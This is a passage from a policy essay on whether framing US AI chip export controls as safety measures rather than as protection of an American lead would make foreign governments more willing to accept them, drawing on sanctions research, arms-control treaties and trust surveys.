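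A real ceiling would also be hard to dismiss as a trick, because countries behind the United States could catch up while American developers stayed below it. Export controls could prevent them from catching up by denying them the chips they needed to reach the ceiling, so an excluded state would want to negotiate the ceiling and the controls together.

### Evidence on how others judge motives

The most direct evidence is an August 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese officials had moved to discourage purchases of the H20, partly because senior leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. If so, a stated motive made Beijing less willing to accept even a relaxation of the controls. But China also wanted to support its own chip makers and said it was worried about hidden controls in Nvidia's products, so the remark may have been just an excuse.

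Research on sanctions is more systematic, but it focuses more on who imposes a measure than on why. In *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018), Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit studied Israelis' reactions to the European Union's decision to label goods from West Bank settlements. The decision increased hostility towards Europe and support for hardline policies. Respondents became more willing to make concessions only when they considered a comprehensive boycott by a country they saw as friendly. A mild measure, like a licence requirement, may therefore cause resentment without greatly changing what people want their government to do.

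Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo interviewed residents of Oakland and Los Angeles about their encounters with police and courts for *Trust in the Law* (2002). People who trusted the officials' motives were more willing to accept decisions, including ones that went against them. This is the pattern we would expect if the safety argument is right, but a trade ministry with its own lawyers and its budget at stake may not react to controls as a driver does to a traffic stop.

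Chemical weapons offer a better comparison between states. India rejected the NPT as discriminatory, but it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, declared a stockpile it had previously denied, and finished destroying it in 2009. The convention bans chemical weapons for every party, and Russia and the United States have since destroyed their declared stocks. India's different responses to the two treaties suggest that equal obligations matter. However, India also gave up less by joining the convention, because chemical weapons are of little use to a country that can build nuclear ones.

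The Chemical Weapons Convention places equal obligations on its members, but this did not end the dispute over exports. In 1992 the Australia Group, a supplier club for chemical and biological goods, told other governments that it would review its controls with the aim of lifting them for countries that complied with the convention. It kept the controls, and non-aligned countries have continued to object. The group's members had promised to give up chemical weapons themselves, so they were not protecting a lead in them. Even a believable safety motive therefore does not settle who should decide which buyers to trust.

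India changed its position on missile controls when it joined the states that set them. It became a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, though the United States had invoked the regime's rules against India's purchase of rocket engines in the 1990s. The members' reasons for controlling missile technology had hardly changed in between.

Matthew Kroenig tested reciprocity more directly in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016). He found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and other countries' behaviour on non-proliferation, including whether they sought nuclear weapons. This seriously weakens the case that American restraint on AI would produce compliance abroad. It weakens the claim about acceptance less, since a government can comply with a rule it considers hypocritical.

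No well-known study has asked people in restricted countries to judge a chip control while varying only the reason for it. The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could describe the same licence requirement to 4,000 Brazilians or Malaysians and tell half that it protects an American lead and half that it prevents a catastrophe. They could also vary at random whether American developers face limits and whether a licence takes two weeks or six months. With 2,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a difference in approval larger than

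1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 2,000 + 0.25 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 3 percentage points.

The results would show how much longer people would accept waiting if they were given a better reason. Surveys of the public would leave out the officials who negotiate, so researchers would also need to interview trade and security ministry officials confidentially, preferably before and after a licence refusal.

### Cost and reasons

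A sceptic can reply that governments care about how much a control harms them and use arguments about motive to bargain. European objections to the AI Diffusion Rule largely stopped when the caps ended, although the United States still wanted a lead. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, publicly weighed his concern about the November rule against American companies' investment in his country's semiconductor industry, The Straits Times reported.

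Singapore's concern for its reputation is harder to explain in this way, since it expected the rule to cost it little. In the statement Ang quotes, the government stressed the country's "strong rule of law". Because the Bureau's reason for the rule was diversion, the rule implied that Singapore was helping smugglers. A rule that applied to every large cluster because large clusters are dangerous would have cost Singapore's companies at least as much, but without that implication.

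The reason for a control also affects how much it will cost in the long run. Steinfeld recounts that the United States blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2016 for re-exporting goods to Iran in breach of American sanctions. ZTE reached a settlement and came off the list in 2017. In 2020 the United States listed SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, to keep advanced chipmaking technology from supporting China's military modernisation. ZTE could change the conduct that put it on the list, but SMIC could hardly stop being an advanced Chinese chip maker. Even a government that judged controls only by their cost would therefore want to know whether the reason for a control was something the target could change.

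### Safety as a cover for competition

Foreign governments might suspect that a safety argument is just a more acceptable justification for the old policy. They have some reason to, since American officials have spent years describing AI as a race. Trust in the United States on AI is also low. In a survey of 25 countries that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, a median of 37 percent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent for the European Union and 27 percent for China.

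New wording would do little about this, because a government seeking a lead could use the same words. The United States would be more convincing if it made decisions that such a government would avoid. It could refuse chips to an American developer that failed a safety standard, or license a Chinese laboratory that passed the same standard under outside inspection. Licensing the Chinese laboratory is politically almost unthinkable in Washington, where Moolenaar calls China "our foremost enemy", and there are military reasons for refusing that have nothing to do with safety. Refusing the American developer is more realistic and would not require trusting a rival.

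Making the safety argument without such decisions is also risky, because governments that come to associate warnings about AI with American sales policy may discount a warning that is true. A supplier that wants only a lead in AI would do less harm by admitting it, since Brazil and Malaysia could then negotiate the terms of their cooperation without deciding whether they believe in the danger.
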